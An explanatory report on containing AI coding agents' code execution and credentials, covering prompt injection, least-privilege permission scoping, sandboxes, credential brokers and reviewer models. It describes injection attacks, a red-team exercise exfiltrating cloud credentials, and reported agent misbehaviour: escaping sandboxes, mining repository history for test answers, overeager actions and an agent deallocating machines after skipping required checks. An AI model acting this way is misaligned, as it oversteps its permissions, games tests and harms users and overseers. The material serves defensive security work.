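# Why an AI agent's code execution and credentials can be contained but not removed, and how isolated environments contain them

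## What an agent is and what it is allowed to do

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. In each cycle, the model specifies an action, and the program carries it out and returns the result to the model. Companies use agents to repair software, configure systems and run online services. This work requires access, because an agent cannot fix a program without permission to read and run it, or deliver the fix without some authority to change what other people use. The same access lets the agent do harm when it makes a mistake or somebody tricks it.

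Security engineers can remove an agent's access or limit what the agent can reach with it. How far they can take either approach depends on how the agent works and what its task requires.

### The agent loop

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any operation available to the model, such as reading a file, searching the web or running a command on the computer. The harness is the program around the model that runs the loop, provides the tools and applies the rules.

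Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the steps of the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive, from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the permissions in force, the current folder and the user's request. The model then generates a response. If it is a message to the user, the turn ends. If it is a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder, the harness executes the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. In their general version of the loop, Pirch and colleagues cap the number of rounds, so that the loop stops even if the model never marks the task as complete.

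The model only produces text. The harness, or a program it starts, carries out every action, including file and network access, so engineers can limit access in places that the model's output cannot alter. The loop also has a built-in weakness, because whatever the agent reads, such as a source file, an error message or a web page, goes into the same prompt as the user's request.

### Why text can act as an instruction

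Prompt injection exploits that shared prompt. An attacker places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the agent takes it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may comply.

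Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the user's input separately from the command so that the database treats it only as data. Language models have no equivalent mechanism. As David C explains, a model only predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) from the text so far, and nothing in that procedure separates data from instructions.

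Developers try to add the separation by having the harness label each stretch of text with a role, such as user or tool output, and training models to use tool output without obeying it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal activity, which role the model assigns to a passage. They trained the classifiers on identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. Then they took a conversation about gardening and put all of it under the user label, including the model's own reasoning. The classifiers still gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's reasoning, the same as under the correct labels, which showed that style had outweighed the label. This result comes from one small open model, but they found the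 same pattern in others. On their account, a command in a web page works because it sounds like a user, even though the harness has marked it as tool output.

A coding agent constantly reads text written by strangers. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a connector to GitHub, the code-hosting service, can pass every malware check and still load a README file full of hostile instructions into the prompt. Training makes models better at ignoring such instructions, but neither Anthropic nor David C expects it to stop every attempt. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into misusing its authority by someone who has less. He recommends planning for the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to the agent's tools.

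### Grants, credentials and least privilege

What an attacker gains from a successful injection therefore depends on what the agent may do. A grant is a permission an agent holds, such as running code, reading a database or pushing changes to a repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes permissions as pairs of an operation and a resource, so writing to two different repositories counts as two permissions. It defines an agent's effective authority as every pair the agent can bring about, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

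A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that proves to a service that a request is authorised. Many credentials are bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for their use, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in any way that any other holder can, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If a copy leaks through a log or a chat message, whoever finds it can use it until it expires or its issuer revokes it.

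Credentials also tend to carry more authority than the task requires. Parkinson and colleagues describe a developer who connects a coding assistant to GitHub with an older type of access token. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can open. It needs just two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository.

The classic rule against this excess is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason, given on a page reproduced in Levchenko's lecture *Principles* (2017), was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. They also wanted access to be denied by default and each permission to be justified. Coding agents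 usually start from the opposite default. According to *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), an agent inherits authority over files, credentials and the network as soon as a developer installs it.

Security engineers describe the resulting exposure with two terms, attack surface and blast radius. The *attack surface* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines the first as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The blast radius is the most damage that can follow if someone misleads the agent or it goes wrong by itself. Anthropic treats risk as the likelihood of a failure combined with the damage it could do, and reports that better training has reduced the likelihood while wider access has increased the potential damage. Its developers now routinely give its model Claude enough access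 to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused a year earlier. Instructions to be careful do not shrink the blast radius, because a warning in the prompt removes none of the agent's capabilities. Jarmak (2026) makes this point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* with an incident in which a database and its recovery data were both within reach.

### Three sources of harm

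Anthropic sorts the risks by where the harm starts. User misuse covers people who direct an agent to do something harmful, through malice or carelessness. For example, a developer might have it bypass an annoying check or run a destructive command they do not understand. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but find more ways around restrictions, so Anthropic does not assume that this risk will fall as models improve. External attackers use prompt injection or conventional attacks on the software around the model.

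In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher playing an attacker tricked an employee into launching Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that read like routine set-up steps. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The attacker wrote the instruction, an authorised user issued it, and the model carried it out. A filter that looks for suspicious web pages would not catch this request, because it came from the user. Either a network rule that blocks the outside address or a file boundary that keeps the credentials out of the agent's reach would stop the theft.

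Limits on access work against all three sources because they restrict the operation itself, whatever the reason for it. If a credential never enters the agent's environment, a careless user cannot leak it from there, the model cannot find an inventive use for it, and an attacker cannot extract it. Nobody has to predict how the next attack will be worded. However, a limit that permits an action permits both good and bad uses of it.

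### A bug fix and its grants

Suppose a company keeps its billing program in a private repository, which stores the source code and its full history. The program miscalculates discounts, so a developer asks an agent to fix the bug, install the packages the program depends on, run the tests and push a branch. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a report by the chipmaker's security testers on agents they have attacked, describes almost the same job as a typical use. To do this job, the agent must be granted five permissions.

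1. Reading the repository. If the developer withholds this, the agent cannot find the fault and there is no task left. Misuse exposes the company's private code, along with any passwords that programmers have left in it. Reading is also the route by which a hostile README gets into the prompt.

2. Writing files. An agent that can read but not write can still describe a repair for a person to type in. One that misuses the grant can plant a flaw in the product or weaken a test until it passes. The location of the file matters a good deal. NVIDIA warns about start-up scripts and configuration files that other programs later execute, since the power to write to those amounts to the power to run code.

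3. Running code. Without it the agent hands over a patch that it has never tried. With it, the agent can run far more than the tests. A test suite is itself a program, and this agent can edit it, so permission to run the tests is in effect permission to run anything. NVIDIA treats ordinary test and installation commands as equivalent to arbitrary command execution once an attacker can influence what goes into them.

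4. Installing packages. This requires a network connection to a package registry, a public store of reusable code. If the developer withholds it and a package is missing, the tests may not start, although somebody could install the packages beforehand. The danger is that a malicious package can run its own code during installation. An unrestricted connection can also carry the private source code out.

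5. Pushing a branch. A branch is a separate line of changes that colleagues can review before they merge it into the main version. If the agent cannot push one, the fix stays on the agent's machine until a person collects it. The harm from misuse depends on the credential. With a narrow one, the agent can submit a bad proposal. With a broad one, it can overwrite the main version or alter other repositories.

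An agent that runs under the developer's own account usually also has access that nobody chose to give it for the task: the rest of the developer's files, keys to cloud services, the developer's other repositories and a connection to any address on the internet. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly argues that being assigned a failing test to fix should not give an agent write access to the pipeline, the automated system that builds and releases the software.

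### Removal, containment and residual grants

Removal means withholding a permission so that the agent cannot perform the action at all. The developer can remove the cloud keys, the personal files and the other repositories, and the agent can still fix the discount bug. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a permission is needed by running a task with a full set of permissions, then again with that one missing. If both results pass the same functional tests, the task did not need the permission. In the paper's worked example, a developer wants a function renamed, but a rule file in the repository also contains an instruction to upload an archive to an outside host. The agent can still rename the function when the connection to that host is blocked. This result applies only to that task and those tests, and another task might need the connection.

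A residual grant is one that remains after every grant the task doesn't need has been removed. The residual attack surface is the set of ways to cause harm that these remaining grants leave open. Containment leaves a grant in place but limits what can be reached with it. For the bug fix, removal and containment apply roughly as follows.

| Grant | What removal takes away | Residual grant | What containment adds |
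|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Other repositories, personal files | Reading this repository | A working copy in a sandbox, an environment with limits that hold from outside the code running in it |
| Write files | Start-up scripts, agent settings | Editing the working copy | Human review before a change reaches the main version |
| Run code | Very little while the tests must run | Running almost any program | Sandbox limits on files, processes and network |
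| Install packages | Installation from arbitrary web addresses | Downloading from a registry | An allowlist, which refuses every destination not on it |
| Push a branch | Other repositories, the main version | Pushing to one branch | A credential broker, which holds the token outside the sandbox |

GitHub's own Copilot agent, which does this kind of work, combines both measures. According to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*, some access is removed: the agent can reach only the repository it is working in, and it receives no secrets from the automation system unless somebody adds them to its environment. It can still push, but only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and a person with write access must approve the automated workflows that its proposals trigger. A firewall is on by default. GitHub also keeps comments from people without write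 access to the repository out of the agent's prompt.

Whether a restriction removes permissions or only contains them depends on how finely one counts permissions. Replacing a token for all repositories with a token for one looks like containment if the original token counts as a single broad permission. Parkinson and colleagues count one permission for each operation on each resource, and by that count the change removes many permissions and leaves one intact. Finer counting helps with repositories, files and network addresses, because each has a name that a rule can include or leave out. It helps much less with running code, because even the ordinary command that starts the tests can execute whatever the agent has just written into them.

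## How much access can be taken away task by task

Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs, but companies mostly assign permissions by role. An engineer gets every permission that engineers ever need, because changing each person's access for every task would take administrators too long. An agent's task usually arrives as written text, so a program can read it and choose the permissions before work begins. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes a design that does this and provides a dataset for testing it.

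### Three checks on each permission

In Noyan's design, an agent receives a permission only if a role ceiling, a task classifier and a list of forbidden combinations all allow it.

The role ceiling is a fixed list of the permissions an agent working for a given department may hold. In Noyan's fictional company, an engineering agent may read databases but a legal agent may not. The ceiling is the same for every task in a department, so an agent summarising a README could hold the same permissions as one debugging a live service.

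The task classifier, a separate model, narrows that list by estimating from the user's request how likely the task is to need each permission. Riskier permissions require a higher estimate. If an engineer asks for a summary of a page in Confluence, the company's internal wiki, the agent keeps permission to read Confluence and loses the twelve other tools that its ceiling allows.

Noyan expects a compromised agent to invent reasons for more access, so the agent has no part in choosing what it gets. Agents that haven't been attacked also take more access than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a weaker one would have been enough.

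The list of forbidden combinations covers permissions that are acceptable separately but dangerous together, such as reading a database and sending email outside the company. When the first two checks produce a forbidden pair, the system withholds the permission that allows outside communication. Because neither this list nor the role ceiling depends on the wording of the request, an attacker who tampers with the request can fool the classifier but cannot get the agent a forbidden pair or any permission beyond its role ceiling.

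To test the design, Noyan had a language model write 600 requests that employees in six departments might make. In a separate pass, a model labelled each request with the minimum permissions it needed from a list of 15. Requests typically needed two to four. In 46 cases, a department's ceiling wrongly excluded a permission that a plausible request needed. For example, three departments could not read email, although they routinely received it from outside. After Noyan revised the ceilings and the company policy, three such cases remained.

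### What the test removed

Noyan weights the permissions by risk. Four have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2 and three have a weight of 1, so an agent with all 15 has a weighted access of (4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31. Noyan trained the classifier, a small language model called RoBERTa-large, on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) reports these averages, measured against an agent that holds all 15 permissions.

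| Checks in use | Weight removed, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks that lose a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Almost all of the reduction comes from the classifier. The role ceiling adds only 0.2 percentage points, all from two tasks in which it wrongly removed something the task needed. The share removed includes such mistakes, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The baseline also inflates the reduction, because a company with role ceilings has already removed some of this access. The classifier still removes 78.3% of the access that role ceilings leave in place.

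A better classifier could remove little of the remaining access, according to this reference's own calculation from Noyan's averages. After the ceiling and the classifier, 31 − 26.15 = 4.85 of weighted access remains per task. Only about 0.53 of that is over-granted, meaning that the task does not need it. The task needs the other 4.32, about nine tenths, and that access can still do harm if someone misleads the agent. Eliminating every over-grant would raise the share removed from 84.4% to about 86%, and restoring the permissions that tasks wrongly lost would lower it again.

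Those wrongly lost permissions are the main drawback. Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks should lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of granted permissions should be correct (a precision of 0.90). No setting met both conditions. At the same confidence thresholds, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, denied a needed permission in 14% of tasks, compared with 21% for the small classifier, but the unneeded permissions it granted had a weight of 0.91 per task, compared with 0.53.

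If an agent lacks a permission it needs for a task, it must either fail or ask a person for more access. Asking may restore much of the access that was removed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

Some of the errors come from permissions that are too broad for any classifier to grant correctly. Permission to read the database accounts for 34% of the over-granted weight, and it covers both harmless tables and sensitive records. Noyan proposes splitting it by the sensitivity of the data. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends setting limits within each tool, such as which file or recipient a call may name and how much data it may return to the model. Noyan calculated that handing only the decision on external email to a fixed allowlist would raise precision from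 0.915 to 0.940 and reduce the share of tasks losing a needed permission from 21% to 18%.

Every request in the test is synthetic and harmless, so the results do not show how the classifier would handle one written to deceive it. With only 100 test tasks, the 95% confidence interval around the 23% figure runs from about 16% to 32%. The labels rest on one reviewer's check of 60 requests. The training and test requests also come from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned each department's habits instead of what tasks require.

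The classifier also works only from the opening request. An agent investigating an outage may seem to need only the ticket, then discover from the ticket that it must also read a repository and run code. Granting those permissions in advance restores much of the excess access, but the agent can't continue without them.

### Running tasks with tools missing

Noyan's test compared lists of permissions without having an agent carry out the tasks. In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 325 simulated tasks involving 160 tools and took tools away to see which tasks failed. Shi and colleagues used the same principle in *Aletheia*.

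In one type of task, agents had to find a failed software release in a set of logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%, but removing the terminal barely changed it, because agents read copies of the logs from cloud storage instead. When agents had the terminal, they used it to search the logs in 31% of runs, so a method based on how often agents use a tool would have kept the terminal.

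From these trials, Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict which sets of tools are sufficient. They grouped the tasks into about seven roles and used a second model to assign each new task to a role based on its description. The average role has 9.9 tools, down from 45.7. With these smaller sets, agents completed 78.2% of tasks, compared with 79.4% when every tool was available.

That loss is much smaller than Noyan's 23%, but the two figures measure different things. Noyan counts a task as impaired if it lacks any permission on its label, whereas an agent can sometimes complete the task without that permission. Noyan's figure may therefore overstate how many tasks would fail.

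Luo and colleagues also tested 486 prompt injection cases. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of them when it had every tool, and in 6.1% when it had the reduced sets, mostly in tasks that needed write access. Removing tools can therefore block most of these attacks with little effect on the agent's work, and the attacks that still succeed depend largely on access the task requires. The exact rates may not hold for current agents, because the environments were simulated and the models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old.

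### Forbidden combinations

Some dangers come from combinations of permissions. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three properties that let an attacker steal data when one agent has all of them: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent follows them by sending the private data out through the external channel. Removing any one of the three properties stops this attack. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public issues, which anyone can write, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed the private data.

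Noyan's forbidden combinations apply this idea to pairs of permissions. An agent that can read the database cannot also make web requests or send external email, except in departments whose normal work requires that pair of permissions. An agent that can read uploaded files cannot also make web requests.

These rules had no effect when applied after the trained classifier, because its output never contained a forbidden pair. Noyan therefore also tested them as a fallback for when an attacker has bypassed the classifier and the agent holds all the access its role allows. In three of the six departments, the rules removed between 11.5% and 13.6% of the weighted access. They also blocked legitimate work there, stopping 6% of tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics. In the other three departments, the rules removed no access and blocked no tasks.

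The blocked tasks show why rules against combining permissions work badly on a broad set of permissions. All 28 of the blocked data and analytics tasks needed web requests, and none needed to read an uploaded file. But every department's ceiling includes uploaded files, so the rule against combining the two withheld web requests anyway. Across the three departments, 56 of the 57 blocked tasks did not need both permissions in the pair that blocked them. Noyan suggests enforcing the rules during the task instead, by refusing the second permission only after the agent has used the first, but this approach is untested.

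A rule enforced during a task must account for what the agent has already read. If an agent reads customer records and then gives up its database access, the records are still in its prompt. Parkinson and colleagues therefore propose permanently recording the kinds of access held during a session. An agent that had read both private data and untrusted text could not obtain an external channel, even after giving up the permissions it used to read them.

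Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a similar limit to whole sessions. An agent may have at most two of the three properties, and an agent that needs all three must work under human supervision or another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes making changes as well as communicating. The rule also permits a one-way switch within a session. For example, an agent can start with internet access and no private data, then lose its ability to communicate when it starts using internal systems.

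### Closing access during a task

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has developed the one-way switch into a fuller design. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a Google design that makes a separate access decision for each action by a person or an agent. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, contrasts this with Cloudflare's design, which first shrinks the set of possible actions so that fewer decisions can go wrong.

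When a task starts, the design fixes a capability ceiling, which is the most the agent may do during that task. The system begins with a pre-approved template that lists the operations allowed for that type of task. It keeps only the operations that both the agent service and whoever started the task are authorized to perform, then applies the data owners' rules. The agent cannot raise this ceiling, and work that needs more access must start as a new task.

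Within the ceiling, a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet removes access as the task proceeds and never restores it, mainly to stop data from leaking. When the agent requests protected data, the harness fetches the data but withholds it from the model until the paths through which it could leak are closed.

Silverlock illustrates this with an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night. At the start, the agent's ceiling lets it fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, open a support case with a vendor and post one summary to the finance team's channel. The task has ten minutes to finish.

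The agent first requests the processor's report. Company policy classes the report as protected, so the harness withholds it and starts removing the connections to the processor and to vendor support. The harness cancels unfinished work, the network closes the affected connections, and each control confirms that it has applied the new limits. The model receives the report only after every confirmation has arrived, and then reads the ledgers.

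One ledger entry contains an injected instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent follows it and tries to open the case, but the harness blocks the attempt because that operation is no longer available. The network would separately block a direct connection to the same address. The agent can still report its result to the finance team, but only in a fixed format with a status, some totals, and no free-text field that could hold the account history.

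The injection fooled the model, but the data stayed inside the company. Silverlock acknowledges three ways in which data could still leak: an attacker might control an approved destination, the permitted output format might be too broad, or traffic might bypass the controls. The example is a worked design and doesn't measure how many legitimate tasks the ratchet would interrupt, though Silverlock expects broad policies to block harmless work.

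The method suits tasks that can finish using outside services early. The reconciliation agent needs the processor only once, before it reads anything else. If it learned from the ledgers that it needed a second report, it would have to stop, and a new task would have to fetch the report. In the discount repair, the harness could install the packages and close the connection to the registry before giving the model any private code. It could not close the connection to the repository, because pushing the branch is the last step.

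Timing also matters when an attack arrives before the agent's access is reduced. In *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, Dongol (2026) studies this in simplified models of agents, using proofs checked by computer. Dongol compares each agent with an identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text, and asks whether the attacker can cause any extra leak or action. An agent passes if it loses every tool an injected instruction could call, at or before its first reading of untrusted text. It fails if it reads a hostile email and then a secret before losing those tools, because the email's instruction can send the secret out first. It also fails if it loses the tools after reading the email but before reading the secret, because the instruction can still send out whatever the agent already had in memory.

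Protected data triggers Cloudflare's ratchet, whereas untrusted text triggers Dongol's lock. Under Cloudflare's ratchet, a hostile document that arrives before any protected data could therefore make the reconciliation agent open a false support case, though the agent would have no ledgers to attach. Silverlock covers part of this gap by starting a task in the restricted state, or refusing to run it, if nobody has classified its initial inputs. Dongol's results support the rule that access never returns during a task, because an agent fails the test if it regains its tools while the injected text is still in its prompt but passes if it starts a fresh session.

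Removing access earlier is safer, but it can make the task impossible. Dongol describes an agent that must pay a bill containing an instruction to pay the attacker too. Removing the payment tool before the agent reads the bill stops both payments. A list of approved payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks the transfer to the attacker, but an injected instruction could still make it pay an approved company twice.

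## Why some access has to stay

In Dongol's example, a rule allowing only one payment per bill would stop the agent from paying an approved company twice, but the agent could still pay the wrong amount or pay a bill that the company disputes. Each rule prevents some mistakes, but others remain possible as long as the agent decides anything about the payment.

The same reasoning applies to agents in general, and it has three premises.

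1. The task requires a certain effect, such as a changed file, a restarted server or a payment.
2. Whatever produces that effect when the agent asks for it can also produce it at the wrong time or on the wrong target.
3. The agent's judgement of when to ask is not perfectly reliable.

If all three hold, some attack surface remains, because any agent that can do the task can also do some harm. How much harm it can do depends on what it can reach.

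The first premise is nearly true by definition for a single task, but the required effects change from task to task. Parkinson and colleagues describe an attack on a coding assistant that a token limited to reading one repository would have prevented. The user's next task, fixing a failing build, needs permission to write code, and the one after that may need another repository. Choosing permissions separately for each task helps, but in Noyan's test the task needed most of the access left after scoping.

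A mechanism that screens an agent's requests can refuse only the wrong requests its designers can describe in advance, such as a payment to an unknown account. Refusing every wrong request would require the designers to know in advance which request is right, and a company with that knowledge could write an ordinary script instead of using an agent. Companies use agents where the decision depends on evidence found during the work, such as which file contains the fault. An agent that has more to decide can misuse its permissions in more ways.

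Microsoft describes a case in which all three premises held. Its Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Microsoft had instructed it to complete five safety checks before deallocating virtual machines, which means shutting them down and releasing their hardware. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe and went ahead. No attacker was involved and no credential leaked. The agent needed the power to deallocate machines, and its command was wrong only because it had not completed all five checks.

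### Running code

In the billing repair, the developer might remove the shell, the program that accepts typed commands, and let the agent only start the tests. This barely limits what the agent can execute, because it can edit the tests to run any code. Build tools also run whatever scripts the repository contains.

Anthropic had to account for this when it built auto mode, a setting in Claude Code in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Users can write standing approvals that let certain commands skip review. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness suspends any approval that covers the whole shell, a language interpreter such as Python, or a package manager's run command, because each would let the agent run arbitrary code. Anthropic concedes that no list of such approvals can be complete. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now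 the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a standing approval for shell commands, and that many of these rules covered an interpreter.

No checker can read every program and perfectly identify the harmful ones to refuse. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Take any yes-or-no question about what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer correctly for every program.

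No checker can determine, for every program, whether it will ever delete the customer folder. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any calculation ever finishes. A programmer could take a calculation that touches no files and add a last line that deletes the folder. The combined program would delete the folder only if the calculation finished, so checking for the deletion would settle the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every calculation.

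The theorem does not rule out useful checkers. A cautious one can accept only programs that it can prove safe, but it will refuse many harmless ones. Running a program for ten minutes also shows what it does in that time, but that requires a safe place to run it, and the program may behave differently on another machine. Even a perfect prediction of the program's behaviour would not settle whether to allow it. As Anthropic points out, the same push of code can be routine or a leak depending on whether the destination repository is private or public.

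An agent can explain a function, review a proposed change or suggest a repair without running any code. But if it hands over an untested patch, a colleague or an automated build system will run the code later. Denying the agent permission to run code then moves the danger to another machine, which may hold more valuable credentials than the agent's own. Anthropic concluded that agents working on a user's computer have limited usefulness without access to files, a shell and the network.

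### The secret and the authority

A credential combines a secret, which is the string of characters in a key or token, with the authority to make a service act on a request. Security engineers can separate the two and keep the secret from an agent, but the agent still needs the authority to do its job.

Microsoft's rule for its Azure agent is that the sandbox "can use credentials, but it can't possess them". A program outside the sandbox adds the real token to requests it approves.

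The authority has to stay because the agent needs it to do its task. An attacker who controls the agent can make it send requests, and the outside program will attach the token to any that fit its rules. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that a compromised agent can abuse a service without seeing the secret.

Withholding the secret still greatly limits what an attacker can do. An attacker who copies the token from the billing repair can use it without the agent. If the token stays outside the sandbox, the attacker has to work through the agent, while the task is running and within the limits the outside program enforces. They can still have the agent push a branch containing a flaw. Similarly, an agent allowed to read customer records could copy them into its answer without knowing the database password.

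The developer can also remove the agent's authority to push and have a colleague push the branch instead. The colleague then uses their own authority to push the agent's proposed changes, so the outcome depends on how well they check them.

### How often judgement fails

The third premise is about error rates, which companies now measure. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. When attackers could adapt over 100 attempts, they succeeded about 5–6% of the time.

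Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because its models scored too well for the results to distinguish between them, according to the July system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5. The replacement uses attacks that worked against several models, taken from public competitions. In September, Anthropic reported that these attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

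A rate of 0.1% is low for one encounter but not for a large deployment. Suppose a company's agents meet 10,000 hostile texts and each has an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The chance that every attack fails is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. After 1,000 encounters, the chance of at least one success is already 63%. Real hostile text is often cruder than the benchmark's selected attacks, so the true number could be much lower. It could also be higher, because real attackers can study a target and try again.

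Gray Swan tests that second possibility with an automated attacker, which trains on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then gets 200 attempts at each scenario against a new one. According to Anthropic's September card, 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. With added probes, which scan what the agent reads for injected instructions, 2.05% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 18 scenarios. Anthropic describes the test as deliberately permissive, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task or fail so many times unnoticed.

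Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it pursues the user's goal by means the user never authorised. In one incident, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode's reviewer is meant to stop such actions. It reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

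The reviewer's error rate varies widely with the test. The highest rate comes from a stress test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, that used deliberately ambiguous instructions.

| Dangerous actions in the test | Share the reviewer missed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions by agents at Anthropic | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
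| One dangerous command in each of 1,053 test sessions | 11% | Anthropic |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% | Anthropic |
| Actions in 128 cloud and server scenarios | 81% | BestHub |

The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary work because the actions were real, but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the branch's history.

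The stress test used an older version of the reviewer, and another Claude model labelled the actions, with some human checks. More than a third of the actions never reached the reviewer, because the harness allows some kinds, such as edits inside the project folder, without review. Among those that did, the miss rate was still 70%. The test was built from cases in which consent was hard to judge, so the result is weak evidence about the average session, but it is consistent with Anthropic's account of where the reviewer fails.

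A stricter reviewer would miss fewer overeager actions but block more harmless ones. Auto mode first applies a fast filter, then has the model reason about whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. A reviewer that blocked every action would miss nothing, but the agent could do no work.

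### Narrow tools instead of a shell

Some engineers would avoid much of this by never giving an agent a shell. In *Why giving your coding agent shell access is a bad idea*, Gasperowicz (2026) proposes typed functions, which accept only certain kinds of input and operations. A database function might offer create, update, delete and status. The function holds the database credential, and the agent can neither read the credential nor reach the underlying computer. If somebody tricks the agent, the damage cannot extend beyond that database. Gasperowicz, whose company Monk sells such functions, adds that a sandbox does nothing to limit a powerful key placed inside it.

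This is right about the key, and typed functions reduce the danger in the second premise by leaving fewer wrong targets. They can't eliminate it if one of the operations is "delete", because the agent can still name the wrong record. For software repair, typed functions fail at the most important step, running the tests, because a function that runs them can do almost anything a shell can.

Developers also have to write typed functions before the agent needs them. McKerchar notes that every connection requires its own definition and that the agent can no longer improvise or explore an unfamiliar service. He recommends typed functions for a company's three to five most sensitive connections, such as payments and identity management. They suit work with a small, stable set of operations, such as listing firewall rules or changing the number of servers behind a website.

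Gasperowicz accepts giving an agent a shell when the machine is disposable, the credentials are short-lived, a person is watching, or the work is a throwaway experiment. A bug fix in a temporary sandbox can meet the first two conditions. The agent can then use both approaches, with a shell for work inside the sandbox and typed functions for requests to anything outside it.

### Separating the plan from the data

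CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, reduces the harm that can result if a model obeys hostile text. One model receives the user's request, but not the untrusted data, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from the untrusted data. A conventional program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks a policy before each action.

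Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in some meeting notes. The plan is to open the notes, extract the address and send the report. An instruction hidden in the notes to forward the user's other files has no effect, because the model that reads it cannot add a step. The notes could still contain the attacker's address. A policy of sending reports only to colleagues would block that address, but the attacker could still get the report sent to the wrong colleague.

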